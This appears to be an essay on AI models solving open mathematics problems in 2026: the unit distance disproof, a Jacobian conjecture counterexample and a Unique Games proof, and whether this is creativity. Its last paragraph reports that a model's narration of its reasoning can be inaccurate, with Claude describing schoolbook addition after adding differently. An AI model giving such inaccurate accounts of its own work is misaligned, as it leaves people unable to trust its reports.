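Each point in a square grid has four nearest neighbours, which gives about two unit distances per point. Erdős got more by using a longer distance in the grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point has 16 neighbours at a distance of √65, and shrinking the grid until that distance equals 1 gives about eight unit distances per point. 65 works because its factors 5 and 13 can be factored further using numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Including another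 such prime, 17, doubles the number of neighbours again, but it also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be larger. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better than such grids.

Mathematicians know many richer number systems, in which writing one number takes more than the two ordinary numbers *a* and *b*. The obvious approach, taking larger and larger pieces of one such system, only leads back to Erdős's bound, according to Will Sawin of Princeton, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The OpenAI model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to ever richer systems. This gives about 1% more pairs for each doubling of the number of points, so the advantage doubles after about 70 doublings. The best known upper limit, from 1984, allows up to 26% per doubling.

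An Ars Technica article that SoylentNews (2026) reposted argues that the model cleverly applied existing ideas but introduced no new technique. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) calls the move to ever richer systems "a novel ingredient". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the number theory was decades old but nobody had used it this way on points in a plane. In Boden's terms this is combinational creativity, and it produced knowledge that was not in the training data, because the answer most experts expected was wrong.

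Bloom thinks that solving the problem would have required a person to spend serious time on it, assume Erdős was wrong, think of moving the grid into other number systems and know a specialised branch of number theory. The model met all four conditions, which he credits to patience and breadth of knowledge beyond any human's.

### A formula with 1,329 cancellations

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in its general form in 1939, was that every polynomial map with a constant, non-zero Jacobian determinant can be undone by another polynomial map. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication, and its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near a point. For instance, (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and (*x*, *y*) → (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes it. Several mathematicians published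 proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the company's model Claude Fable. With *u* = 1 + *xy*, it sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(3*u* + 1)
*y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(3*u* + 1)
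2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can recover the starting point. A reader can check this by hand. For example, at the second point the last line gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

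Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains why trying formulas at random would probably never have found this one. The map consists of three polynomials of degree at most seven, so its determinant could have degree up to 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant must cancel. The three polynomials in the map have only 360 coefficients to adjust, and a typical system with so many more conditions than adjustable numbers has no solution. Mathematicians have since found a geometric explanation that makes the cancellation less mysterious. Tao's calculation makes blind search an unlikely explanation, but it does not show how Claude found the formula.

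### A code that experts did not recognise

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026, is harder to describe as a combination of known parts. A unique game is a list of conditions on pairs of unknowns, such as "*x* − *y* leaves remainder 3 when divided by 10", in which the value of one unknown fixes the other. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that when not all the conditions can be met at once, it can be extremely hard to tell whether nearly all or hardly any can be. If so, and if P ≠ NP, as nearly everyone assumes, then for many practical problems no fast method can get closer to the best solution than known methods do.

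Proofs in this field usually turn each value into a long string of bits, so that a checker can detect cheating by reading only a few of them. The standard choice is the long code. With three possible values, the long code for the value 2 lists the second bit of each three-bit string from 000 to 111, which gives 00110011. A noise test picks one of the eight strings, flips a few of its bits at random and checks whether the code has the same entry for both versions. A genuine code word usually passes, because its entry depends on a single bit that the noise rarely flips.

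The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, read OpenAI's paper on the night of its release. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and that the code is recursive and is neither the long code nor the later short code. The paper also proves the main consequences of the conjecture directly. But she found that it cited earlier results for no clear reason and was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code.

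Her judgement carries weight because she knew the existing codes well, but it was a first impression, formed when, as Aaronson wrote, apparently no human had understood the proof. The strategy, a code with a noise test, was familiar, so the proof did not transform the field in Boden's sense. But if a code that surprises a specialist counts as mere recombination, so does nearly everything human mathematicians do.

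Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November Anthropic released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and soon afterwards a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture on the difficulty of certain calculations.

### What search, checking and rewards contribute

For its October release, OpenAI gave a single model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. The model produced 372 families of results and used about three hours of computing per solution, according to thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*. It therefore failed on most of the problems. Thousands of AI agents had earlier taken 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports.

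Long search only helps if the attempts are good, since random strings of symbols almost never form a proof. This weakens the sceptical argument that the credit belongs to the search. Human mathematicians also discard most of their ideas, but a company can run thousands of attempts at once.

Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This lets a model's developers separate the few successes from the many failures without waiting for human referees. The checker supplies no ideas, though, and it guarantees only what the Lean code states. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code for the Navier–Stokes proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two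 different proofs.

Reinforcement learning weakens premise 1 of the original argument more directly. When developers reward a model for correct solutions, it learns from its own attempts, which no person wrote. In 2017, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from the rules and games against itself. Language models start from human text, however, and it is sometimes unclear how much their output draws on particular people's work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying the unusual approach to fluid equations that he and Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

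### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem almost always brought new insights, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. A proof that nobody can read solves the problem without giving mathematicians those insights.

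Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, answered in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed. The human proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. But each part of that proof had an author who understood it, which is not true of an AI proof on the day of its release. People can come to understand an AI proof quickly, as they did with the unit distance disproof. Alon and colleagues published a shorter version, which they had checked themselves, along with the announcement.

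The declaration doesn't dispute that the results are new, and the argument from recombination is no longer a reason to dismiss them. It might still apply to the choice of questions. People posed all three problems above, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that mathematicians often arrive at new conjectures while struggling with old ones. None of these results tests whether a model would find a fruitful question by itself, or change the rules of a subject, as the inventors of the new geometries did and few other mathematicians have.

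A new theorem also does not show that the model reached it as a person would. Bloom's explanation of the unit distance result depends on ways in which the model is unlike people. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI published solutions to ten other open problems in August, each with the model's narration of its thinking. Mathematicians could compare these narrations with their own working notes, but the narrations may be inaccurate. For example, Claude described the schoolbook method for 36 + 59 after adding the numbers in another way.
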